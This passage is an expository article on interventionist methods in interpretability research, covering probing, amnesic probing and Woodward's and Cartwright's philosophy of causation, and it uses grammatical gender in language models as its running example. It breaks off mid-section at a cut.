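# Interventionist tests for whether internal representations causally drive neural network outputs

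## Why finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability research studies what these numbers represent and what they do. In a typical result, researchers recover a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations alone. This does not show that the network uses the property to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The reasoning behind these tests comes largely from the philosophy of causation, which had long dealt with the problem that two things can occur together without either causing the other.

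Grammatical gender is a convenient example. Spanish adjectives agree with their nouns, so a full moon is *llena* (feminine) and a full glass is *lleno* (masculine). In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) collected nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in Spanish and about as many in French. They ran the nouns through several BERT-style language models (networks that learn by filling in missing words) and looked for gender in the final layer. The simplest of their three methods, taking the difference between the average vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns, worked best. Models that write text from left to right also encode gender. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports internal features for masculine gender in Llama 3 and Aya-23, many of them shared across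 several languages.

Suppose a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as its input) detects feminine gender in a model's activations at *luna* in the phrase *la luna está*. The model may use that encoded gender to make *llena* more likely as the next word. But the article *la* is feminine too, and the model could get the agreement from there without using the gender encoded at *luna*. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases.

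### A network as a set of equations

A unit computes one number, its activation. A layer is a group of units that compute at the same stage, and its activation vector, $h$, lists their activations. If the layer has $d$ units, $h$ is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector $w$ of length one, and the dot product $h \cdot w$ measures how far $h$ lies along it. Several directions span a subspace. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A language model's forward pass produces a score, called a logit, for each word or word-piece in its vocabulary, and the softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

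Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds something to the vector it receives. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and $m^l$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The equation has a variable on the left and its causes on the right, and so does every other step of the forward pass. That makes the network a causal model as it stands. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables with one mechanism for each, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others.

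An intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. In a small network from Geiger and colleagues, one hidden unit computes $H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), this unit has the value 1 and the output is positive. If we set $H_1$ to 0 and run the remaining equations as before, the output falls to zero, although the input has not changed. The philosopher James Woodward defines a cause in terms of such manipulations.

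A network's equations are known from its code and weights, but nobody knows in advance which activations, or combinations of activations, represent gender.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as nouns marked feminine or masculine, and tests the probe on held-out examples. High accuracy shows that the representation $h$ contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

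Information theory defines how much information the activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$, such as a noun's gender. This quantity is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected prediction loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting that loss from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the information. If half the nouns are feminine, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about gender.

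The layers up to and including the probed one turn the input into $h$, and the later layers turn $h$ into logits. The probe is trained only on $h$ and the labels, so scrambling every weight in the later layers would not change its accuracy. We therefore cannot tell from that accuracy alone what the later layers do with $h$.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, an exact copy of an English language model with one unit added to some layer. The unit takes the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, so a probe on this layer can read the subject's gender perfectly. But the unit has no outgoing weights, so no other activation depends on it. The copy therefore behaves like the original on every input, and setting the unit to any other value does not change the logits.

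The example is contrived, and Sutter and colleagues agree that real models contain no such artificial units. But they argue that trained networks often contain directions that separate inputs by a feature, even though the computation may not depend on them. A layer that reads $h$ only through a weight matrix $W$ ignores every change $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$, and $h$ can carry information in those ignored directions. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. A good enough decoder might succeed, but the pond would still not represent the word. Similarly, according to *Use and usability* (2026), a state that one brain area cannot pass on to other parts of the system would have no role in producing behaviour, however well an outside observer could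 decode it.

### Two early studies and their revision

Two papers from 2020 tested this concern experimentally. In one of them, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They trained a comparison encoder on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Probes then had to tell past from present using the sentence vectors, with chance at 50%. For one recurrent encoder, probe accuracy was 82.79% when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% in the comparison. The same test for whether the subject was singular or plural gave 78.81% and 79.53%.

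Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the vectors for single words that had been trained earlier on other text. When encoders trained on the full data started with random vectors instead, tense accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. The embeddings do not explain everything, because encoders that started with random vectors still encoded tense above chance, and did so about equally well whether tense was useful for their task (63.75%) or not (63.07%). In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues scattered the letter *c* at random through half the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

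This result shows that a probe can find information that the task does not need. It does not show that the trained network ignored tense, because an encoder trained without any present-tense sentences might respond to one in any way, and the study did not alter the vectors to find out.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear classifier for a property on BERT's activations, then altered the activations by removing the directions the classifier relied on. For a single direction $w$, the removal is $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$. They repeated this with a new classifier each time until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They then passed the resulting vector to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

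| Property removed from the final layer | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity label | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
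| End of phrase | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Without any erasure, the model scores about 94% because its input includes the word it has to predict. Probes detected phrase boundaries (the last two rows) with 83–85% accuracy, yet erasing them did no harm. When the target word is hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy starts at 57.71% and the same erasure lowers it by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much removing it hurts performance, though with six properties that is weak evidence. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the final layer. Removing the boundaries from middle layers did somewhat more damage, so a model can use a property in one layer but not in another.

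The large drops in the table have held up less well. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, so random removal was bound to do nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, re-ran the top three rows. In two of the three, random removal did more damage than removing the property, which by the method's own rule means there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, computed from class averages, and LEACE provably erases all linear information about the property. Removing fine-grained part of speech with these methods left word accuracy at 65% and 71%, while random removal of equal size left it at about 94%. So BERT does seem to depend on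 part of speech when it predicts words, but the drop from losing it is 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, but that result still looks fairly safe. An imprecise eraser tends to cause too much damage, so imprecision is a poor explanation for finding none.

### Present, effective, used

Discussions of these results often confuse three claims. Information is *present* in an activation if someone can decode it. The activation has an *effect* if changing it changes the output. The network *uses* the information if the activation affects the output because it carries that information.

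How well a probe can read information from activations does not show how much those activations affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, swapping activations between images to measure their effect. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping them had almost no effect. In the middle layers, the activations at those positions influenced the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke language-model activations into separate features and disabled them in groups. Disabling features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour, while disabling features that the probe and model shared flipped the output far more often. A probe's weights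 also do not identify a single target for intervention. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two geometrically different sets of directions sorted a medical model's failures into three kinds with nearly the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%.

Even when an intervention changes a network's output, it may not show that the network uses the targeted property. One vector carries many properties at once, so an intervention aimed at gender can also disturb number, topic, or the computation as a whole. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports cases where projecting out a probe's direction hurt performance more than projecting out any of 200 comparable random directions, yet the property was still in the activations afterwards. Because the property remained, these experiments did not show how the network behaves without it.

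Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines representation in a way that lets experiments test whether a network uses the information found in it. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, each with its own test.

*Information.* The pattern carries information about the property. A successful probe establishes this, and ordinary probing establishes nothing more.

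The *use* condition requires that the system use the information about a property to perform its task. The test is an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, leaves probes for all other properties roughly unchanged, and worsens the output "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the intervention removes grammatical number, the expected change is for both to move towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output may well be worse, but the model still has the information that the subject is singular, so the intervention affected something else, probably tense.

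The activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers can change the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while holding other properties steady. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable.

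By this standard, amnesic probing only approximates a test of use. Harding notes that the eraser removes what linear probes can find, so the property may still be recoverable by nonlinear means, and that the eraser may also remove other properties. The 2025 re-run supports the second criticism. However, the standard can't be fully met, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding suggests choosing a finite list of properties and comparing the side effects on them with those of random interventions of the same size.

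Removing an activation that the network normally uses can also have little effect, because later layers can compensate. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly made up for the missing one. Such compensation cannot explain Elazar and colleagues' result on phrase boundaries, because they erased the information after the last layer that could have made up for it.

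*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion of misrepresentation but endorses criteria similar to the other two. It argues that representing correctly or incorrectly does not explain success or failure on its own. This dispute matters less for testing, because the same kind of intervention works on inputs that the model gets right. A tester can push the activation at *luna* towards masculine, hold everything else fixed, and check whether *lleno* becomes more probable than *llena*. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) runs interventions on gender agreement in several languages, using pairs of sentences that differ in little besides gender. It adds a control that keeps the sentences the same but replaces the correct continuations with arbitrary words. An intervention that acts on gender should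 not have the same effect on those words.

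## Woodward's criteria for calling one variable a cause of another

Suppose a researcher pushes the activation at *luna* towards masculine, and *lleno* becomes more likely than *llena*. Whether the encoded gender is a cause of the adjective's ending depends on the definition of a cause. James Woodward's interventionism defines causes by what would happen under interventions. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a minimal criterion: X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X would also change the value of Y.

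In the Spanish example, the variable X could be the component of the activation along some direction, and the variable Y could be the logit of *llena* minus the logit of *lleno*. B is everything the researcher leaves alone, including the weights and the rest of the prompt. If Y is partly random, as when a model samples its next word, the intervention only has to change the probabilities of Y's values.

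The criterion is easy to satisfy, because changing X between just one pair of values need change Y. Woodward discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade. It pecks at a scarlet target and would not have pecked at a blue one, so "whether the target is scarlet" counts as a cause. Woodward accepts this but prefers the claim that the red colour causes the pecking, since that also covers maroon. A stricter criterion requires every intervention that changes X from one value to the other to have the same effect on Y. "Whether the target is scarlet" fails this criterion, because the pigeon stops pecking if the scarlet target is made blue but not if it is made maroon. Woodward thinks there is no clear sense in which either criterion is more correct.

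Even the stricter criterion allows some poor choices of variable. One of them, which Woodward takes from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and never at cyan, but we learn nothing about maroon or green. A language model experiment with a single pair of prompts has the same weakness. If a researcher replaces the activation at *luna* with the one at *vaso* (glass) and the ending changes, the network may have responded to gender, to the last letter of the noun, or to something about these two words. Woodward's remedy, called proportionality, is to prefer the causal claim that shows most fully what the effect depends on. A Spanish test would need many nouns, including feminine ones that end in *o* (*la mano*) and masculine ones that end in *a* (*el mapa*).

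### Total, direct and contributing causes

A cause can act along two paths whose effects cancel. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. If the two effects balanced exactly, giving women the pill would not change how many developed thrombosis, but it would still be wrong to say that the pill has nothing to do with thrombosis. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (2024) uses this case to explain why interventionists look at paths one at a time.

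Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* therefore has several definitions:

- X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or Y's probability distribution, when everything downstream of X is free to respond.
- X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if some intervention on X changes Y while the experimenter holds every other variable in V fixed at some value.
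- X is a *contributing cause* of Y, relative to V, if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the experimenter holds fixed every variable in V outside that chain.

*The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) quotes the definitions of direct and contributing cause in full. The birth control pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If these two effects cancel, the pill is a direct and a contributing cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. To see its direct effect, we have to hold pregnancy fixed.

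The same thing can happen in a transformer. Let $x$ be what an early layer writes along some direction, $m$ what a later layer adds along it, and $y$ what reaches the output:

$$m = -x, \qquad y = x + m.$$

On a run where $x = 2$, the later layer adds $m = -2$ and $y$ is 0. If we set $x$ to 5 and let the rest of the network run, the later layer adds −5 and $y$ is still 0, so $x$ is not a total cause of $y$. If we set $x$ to 5 while holding $m$ at −2, $y$ becomes 3, so $x$ is a direct cause of $y$ relative to the set $\{x, m, y\}$.

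An ordinary knock-out experiment, in which later layers are free to respond, tests for a total cause. If knocking out a component has no effect, the component may still be a contributing cause, because later layers can compensate for its loss, as McGrath and colleagues observed. To test for a contributing cause, the experimenter has to freeze the later layers that might compensate. The values at which they are frozen also matter, since the definitions only require an effect at *some* setting of the other variables. For example, if $y = x \cdot g$ and $g$ is 0 on the prompt under study, changing $x$ has no effect on $y$, but $x$ is still a cause of $y$ because it has an effect when $g$ is not 0.

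Whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on which variables the causal model includes. An activation in layer 3 can be a direct cause of the logits in a causal model with no variables between them, but it may stop being one when we add layer 10's activations to the model. Woodward later removed this dependence for contributing causes. X is a contributing cause of Y, whichever variables we include, if it is a direct or contributing cause relative to at least one set of variables.

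### What an edit must do to count as an intervention

Replacing one mechanism with a constant is close to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses alongside Woodward's. Woodward instead uses a further variable, I, to represent whatever sets the variable's value, and places four conditions on I. This suits interpretability research because researchers cannot set a variable such as "gender" directly. They edit the activations and then have to work out whether the edit was an intervention on gender.

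*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) illustrates the conditions with a medical case. At a maternity clinic in Vienna in the 1840s, many women died of puerperal fever. Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that medical students were carrying material from autopsies on their hands, so he made them wash in chlorinated lime. Deaths then fell sharply. Here X is whether the students' hands are contaminated, Y is whether patients get the fever, and I is the washing.

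*I must cause X.* In the washing example, the washing has to remove the contamination. This condition is trivially met when X is a single activation, because the researcher's code overwrites the number. If X is a concept, the researcher has to check that the edit changed it. Some edits in *Refit the Probe* left the property in place, so they intervened on a direction but not on the property.

I must also act "as a switch", in Woodward's phrase: once I sets X, X no longer depends on its usual causes. If only half the students wash, contamination still depends partly on who came from an autopsy. For a direction $w$ of length one, the edit

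$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot w)\,w$$

meets the condition, because $h' \cdot w = c$ whatever the input was. Steering, which adds a fixed vector $\alpha w$, does not. It gives $h' \cdot w = h \cdot w + \alpha$, and this still varies with the input. Steering can still reveal an effect, since the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the added vector. But the same push might make one noun strongly feminine and another barely feminine, so we can't describe the result as what happens when gender is set to feminine.

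Overwriting a value also controls it at only one layer and position. Later layers can restore the old gender from the article or the original noun. Gender at layer 12 is a different variable from gender at layer 10, and intervening on one does not disconnect the other from its usual causes.

*Every path from I to Y must go through X.* Closing the clinic would violate this condition, because it would keep contaminated students away from the patients but also prevent fever at the clinic in other ways. Woodward calls such manipulations "fat-handed". This is probably the hardest condition for activation edits to meet, because one vector carries many properties. Suppose later layers read grammatical number along a direction $v$, also of length one, with $w \cdot v = 0.3$. Moving the activation 2 units along $w$ then moves it 0.6 units along $v$, so part of any change in the output may be due to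 number. Replacing the whole vector with one from another sentence is worse, because it brings in everything the other sentence had stored at that position. The condition does allow side effects that occur through X. If a later layer reads gender and then adjusts some other activation, that adjustment is part of gender's effect.

The remaining condition is that the intervention I must be statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path bypassing X. Suppose a researcher sets the activation to feminine only in prompts with the article *la* and to masculine only in prompts with *el*. Feminine endings will then coincide with feminine edits even if the endings depend only on the article. Running both edits on every prompt, or assigning them at random, makes the edits independent of the article.

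### How far a relationship holds

One successful intervention satisfies the minimal criterion, but to explain behaviour we need to know how Y varies with X over more than one pair of values. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that explanations rely on invariant generalisations, which stay true under certain sorts of change. Woodward (2000) emphasises that invariance comes in degrees. A generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only within limits. For example, Hooke's law fails when someone stretches a spring too far, but it still helps explain what the spring does before that point.

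Take a unit that contributes to the logit of *llena* according to

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + b),$$

where $s$ is the strength of feminine gender in the activation and $b$ comes from the rest of the sentence. In a sentence with $b = 1$, the simpler equation $y = s + 1$ is correct whenever $s$ is at least −1. A tester who raises $s$ from 0 to 1 finds that $y$ rises by 1, while a tester who raises it from −3 to −2 finds no effect. In another sentence, with $b = -5$, nothing happens until $s$ exceeds 5. The testers do not disagree about the mechanism. They have sampled different parts of its range.

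Woodward reserves the word "stability" for whether a relationship survives changes in background conditions, such as the change from $b = 1$ to $b = -5$. So a tester should report both the values of X for which the equation held and the prompts on which it was tried. If *llena* becomes more likely only when $s$ is twenty times larger than in any ordinary sentence, $s$ still meets the minimal criterion for being a cause, but we learn little about how the network chooses endings in ordinary text.

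### Level invariance and modularity

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, apply the idea of invariance to single equations. An equation is level invariant if it stays true when interventions change the values ("levels") of the variables on its right-hand side. As Cartwright (2009) summarises their thesis, an equation relating variables is a true causal law if it is invariant under interventions on its independent variables.

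Sutter and colleagues added a disconnected gender unit to a copy of a language model. Let $u$ be the unit's value, and suppose that on ordinary sentences the logit of *she* minus the logit of *he* is always $4u$. This equation fits every observation, but changing $u$ from −1 to +1 leaves the logits unchanged, so the equation is not level invariant. Inferring causation from level invariance requires further assumptions, and Cartwright proved theorems about when that inference is valid.

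Modularity is a condition on a whole system of equations. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so it must be possible to replace any one without changing the others. Hausman and Woodward used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. They hold that the Markov condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects.

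*Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) restates Hausman and Woodward's argument after criticism from Cartwright. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The argument relies on "arrow-breaking" interventions on a variable X, which remove all the arrows into X, so that X depends only on the intervention, and leave the other arrows in place. Modularity then implies that if X does not cause Y, the values we give X in this way should be statistically independent of Y.

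Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled how a nerve cell fires. In their model, the voltage across the cell's membrane affects its ion channels, and the currents through those channels affect the voltage. To separate the two directions, they used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a value the experimenter chooses. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* describes the clamp as an arrow-breaking intervention because the currents no longer influence the voltage, while the voltage still influences the channels. Similarly, overwriting an activation in a neural network stops its usual inputs from influencing it, while it still influences later computations.

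Modularity holds by construction for individual activations, because a researcher can overwrite a unit's output without changing the weights elsewhere. Whether it holds for concepts is an open question in each case. If a network stores gender and number along overlapping directions, there may be no way to replace the equation for gender without also changing the one for number. Gender could still have an effect in such a network. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that causal systems generally lack modularity.

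### Fixing the concept and varying its activations

In debates about minds and brains, or gases and molecules, "level" instead means the scale at which we describe a system. Woodward thinks even this use mixes several ideas. A lower level can consist of the parts of things at the higher level, or of details we can ignore when explaining a particular set of facts. We can't always ignore the parts, though. Nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules. Chemists can ignore what goes on inside a nucleus once they know a few quantities such as its mass and charge, but they can't ignore what the electrons are doing.

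Encoded gender stands to individual activations roughly as temperature stands to the motions of molecules. Many patterns of motion produce the same temperature, and many activation vectors can encode "feminine". The condition that matters here is what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Let $L$ be the detailed variables, $U$ the higher-level variable or set of variables, and $E$ the effect. The details are irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $U$ if:

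- some interventions on $U$ change $E$;
- some interventions on $L$ change $E$;
- once an intervention has fixed $U$, further interventions on $L$ that are consistent with that value of $U$ never change $E$.

If $U$ is a function of the details, as it is when we compute gender from an activation vector, the last requirement is that $E(l) = E(l')$ whenever $U(l) = U(l')$. Equivalently, $E(l) = g(U(l))$ for some function $g$, so the details affect $E$ only through $U$.

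A two-unit example shows how this condition can fail. Let the proposed concept be $U = l_1 + l_2$. If the output is $E = 2l_1 + 2l_2$, then $E = 2U$ and the condition holds. If the output is $E = 3l_1 + l_2$, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give $U = 1$, but the outputs are 3 and 1. Changing $U$ still changes the output, but setting $U$ to 1 does not determine what the output will be. Using $3l_1 + l_2$ as the variable instead would satisfy the condition.

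Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realisability, the idea that different physical states can realise the same higher-level state. Multiple realisability requires only that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as $U = 1$. Conditional irrelevance also requires all pairs that add up to 1, including these two, to have the same effect.

To test the condition for gender in a language model, a researcher could proceed as follows.

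1. Choose a measure of the concept, such as $h \cdot w$, and an effect, such as the logit of *llena* minus the logit of *lleno*.
2. Confirm that changing $h \cdot w$ changes the effect.
3. Hold $h \cdot w$ at one value and vary the rest of the vector. This means adding changes $r$ with $r \cdot w = 0$, preferably changes that occur between real sentences.
4. See whether the effect moves.

If the effect does change, the encoding of gender may not be the reason. The same vector also encodes number, and making the noun plural could lower the logits of both *llena* and *lleno* by different amounts. Number is a separate cause, and since $U$ can be a set of variables, a researcher can add number to it and hold that fixed too. With enough variables added, this becomes a test of a whole hypothesised algorithm. If the effect still changes after the researcher has fixed every variable in the hypothesis,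 either $w$ is the wrong direction or the network uses distinctions that the hypothesis leaves out.

The answer also depends on the choice of effect. A gas's temperature and pressure are enough to explain much of its behaviour, but not its specific heat, which depends on quantum mechanics. Similarly, gender might screen off all other details of *luna* from the choice between *llena* and *lleno*, but not from the full list of next-word probabilities. A model that has read *luna* is more likely to continue with words about the night sky than one that has read *mesa* (table), though both nouns are feminine.

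Complete irrelevance is an ideal. Woodward suggests weaker versions: the details might make no difference for almost all values of the variables, or for the most likely values, or $U$ might account for most of the variation in $E$ that the details account for. These versions are reasonable for a network, but the more the details matter, the more the result of "setting gender to feminine" depends on which activation pattern the researcher used. Two groups using different feminine vectors could then correctly report different effects.

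If gender passes the test, a researcher can explain the output in terms of gender without losing anything relevant to it. Passing does not make this explanation better than a complete account in terms of activations, and Woodward does not claim that it does. He also doubts that the conditions are sufficient, because a higher-level variable might satisfy all of them while being scattered over so many details that nobody could measure or manipulate it as a unit. He suspects that a further condition of "coherence" is needed but does not know how to state it precisely. This gap matters for neural networks because researchers can define a variable as almost any function of thousands of activations.

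### Whether a concept can be a cause at all

An old objection holds that only the lowest-level details can be causes. The equations of the forward pass already determine every logit, so it is unclear how a higher-level variable such as gender could also have an effect. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) presents the corresponding puzzle about minds as four claims that can't all be true: (1) mental properties are distinct from physical ones, though physical properties necessitate them; (2) every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms; (3) some events have causal explanations in mental terms; and (4) an event with a complete causal explanation in one set of terms has no causal explanation in any other. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used an argument of this kind, the exclusion argument, to conclude that mental properties cause nothing unless they reduce to physical ones.

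Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that Woodward's own definitions lead back to the exclusion problem. Interventionism seems at first to avoid this problem because it requires only that changing the mental property would change the effect. To apply Baumgartner's argument to a network, let $F$ be whether an activation vector $h$ encodes feminine gender, and let $Y$ be the output.

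1. $F$ is a function of $h$, so any edit that changes $F$ also changes $h$.
2. The vector $h$ affects $Y$ through the later layers, along a path that does not go through $F$ as a separate step.
3. An intervention on $F$ may reach $Y$ only through $F$, and it must be independent of causes of $Y$ that bypass $F$.
4. Every edit that changes $F$ breaks these rules, so there are no interventions on $F$ with respect to $Y$.
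5. Without a possible intervention, $F$ is not a cause of $Y$.

The argument requires $F$ and $h$ to be different variables, and they are, because many vectors encode feminine gender. But Blanchard shows that the same reasoning applies to any object with parts, which leads to conclusions most people wouldn't accept. It implies, for example, that firing a gun can't cause a death, because nobody can change whether the gun fires while holding fixed the state of every particle in it.

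In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) rejects the exclusion argument's requirement to hold the lower-level details fixed when testing whether a higher-level variable X causes Y. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, says that an intervention on X changes its lower-level realiser at the same time, in a way consistent with X's new value. The realiser is not a confounder, because it is not a rival explanation of the change in Y. On this view, the activations that make up a concept are exempt from the rule that an intervention may affect Y only through X.

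A condition called independent fixability explains the exemption. Variables belong in the same causal model only if we can set each one to any of its values, whatever values we give the others. Saying "hello" loudly can't cause saying "hello", because nobody can do the first without the second. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. If we put all three in one model, we can't test what LDL does to the arteries with the other two held fixed, because LDL can't change on its own, but this doesn't show that LDL is harmless. We should take one of the three out of the model, and by the same reasoning we should not list $F$ and $h$ as competing causes of $Y$.

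Independent fixability still allows causation between variables at different scales. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the behaviour of the ion channels in that membrane pass the test, because experimenters can set each separately. Gender at layer 10 and the logits also pass, because a researcher's code can overwrite either one. Gender at layer 10 and the layer-10 vector that encodes it fail because they cannot be set separately, so it makes no sense to say that one causes the other.

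Some philosophers call any intervention that changes a whole and its parts together fat-handed. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* applies this view to neuroscience experiments. Showing someone a face activates a brain region, the fusiform gyrus, and damage to that region impairs face recognition. On the paper's account, each experiment changes the whole and its part at once, and the link between them is not causal, though it can look as though they cause each other. Kistler (2025) proposes building separate models from interventions specific to one level, then merging them into a model that distinguishes causal relations from part-whole relations.

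Researchers testing a network need to distinguish two kinds of edit that are both called "fat-handed". An edit that changes gender along with the activations that encode it is unavoidable and, on Woodward's account, harmless. But if the edit also changes number, then number is a real confounder. The exclusion argument gives no reason to doubt an experiment that has dealt with confounders like number.

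Blanchard argues that if interventions on a whole may vary its parts, as Woodward's reply allows, then the whole can get credit for effects that belong to only some of the parts. Suppose HDL had no effect on the arteries. Raising total cholesterol by raising LDL would still block them, so total cholesterol would pass the minimal criterion even though its HDL part did nothing. Similarly, suppose a network's later layers use a unit $s$ but ignore a unit $p$. If the output is $y = 2s$, some interventions on the sum $s + p$ change the output, so the sum looks like a cause. But the sum fails the test of conditional irrelevance, because the $(s, p)$ values (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum but give outputs of 2 and 0. A tester who accepts Woodward's reply therefore has even more reason to run that test. Blanchard regards the general dilemma, between excluding wholes and giving them too much credit,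 as still open.

*Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* argues that functional properties, which are defined by their causal roles, fail both independent fixability and conditional irrelevance. Many philosophers take mental states to be functional properties. On a simple version, pain is the state that tissue damage causes and that causes avoidance. It is then impossible to set pain to "present" and avoidance to "absent", so the two are not independently fixable, and pain can't cause avoidance. The firing of particular nerve fibres can be fixed independently of avoidance, since a surgeon could cut the connection between the fibres and the behaviour.

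On Harding's account, a pattern represents gender only if the network uses the information to perform its task. If we define "the representation of gender" this way, the claim that it affects the output is partly true by definition. Defining a representation by its causes also creates a problem. Suppose a pattern represents feminine gender only when a feminine noun has caused it. If a researcher writes that pattern into the network while it processes a sentence with a masculine noun, the pattern no longer represents feminine gender, although the later layers respond to it exactly as before. The paper makes the same point about pain. If someone cut the link from tissue damage just as the nerve fibres were about to fire, the firing would no longer count as pain but would still cause avoidance.

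It is safer to define X as a quantity the researcher can set regardless of its causes and effects, such as the value of $h \cdot w$. The researcher can then test separately whether that value represents gender and whether it changes the output.

On conditional irrelevance, the paper argues that the physical states that realise pain are not interchangeable. Replacing the relevant state in a human brain with the one that plays the same role in an octopus or a cyborg would probably produce a seizure or no effect at all, rather than avoidance. This is a serious problem for the view that pain as such, whatever realises it, causes behaviour. It is less serious for a claim about one network, where the feminine patterns only have to be interchangeable within that network. But it does count against inferring that the same cause is at work in two models because both encode gender. One model's feminine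 vector would probably do nothing useful if it were written into another model that stores gender along different directions.

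## When passing the invariance test proves causation

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003) proves that level invariance is a conclusive test of causation in linear deterministic systems. An equation is level invariant if it remains true under interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. In these systems, every causal law passes the test, and any true equation that passes it for every right-hand variable is a causal law with the right coefficients. Earlier defences of the idea that invariance is a test of causation, including Hausman and Woodward's, relied on general arguments and examples. Cartwright wanted a proof because the idea is false under some common meanings of "intervention" and "invariance".

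### Linear deterministic systems

A linear deterministic system is an ordered list of quantities together with a set of causal laws. Each law gives one quantity as an exact weighted sum of quantities that come earlier in the list:

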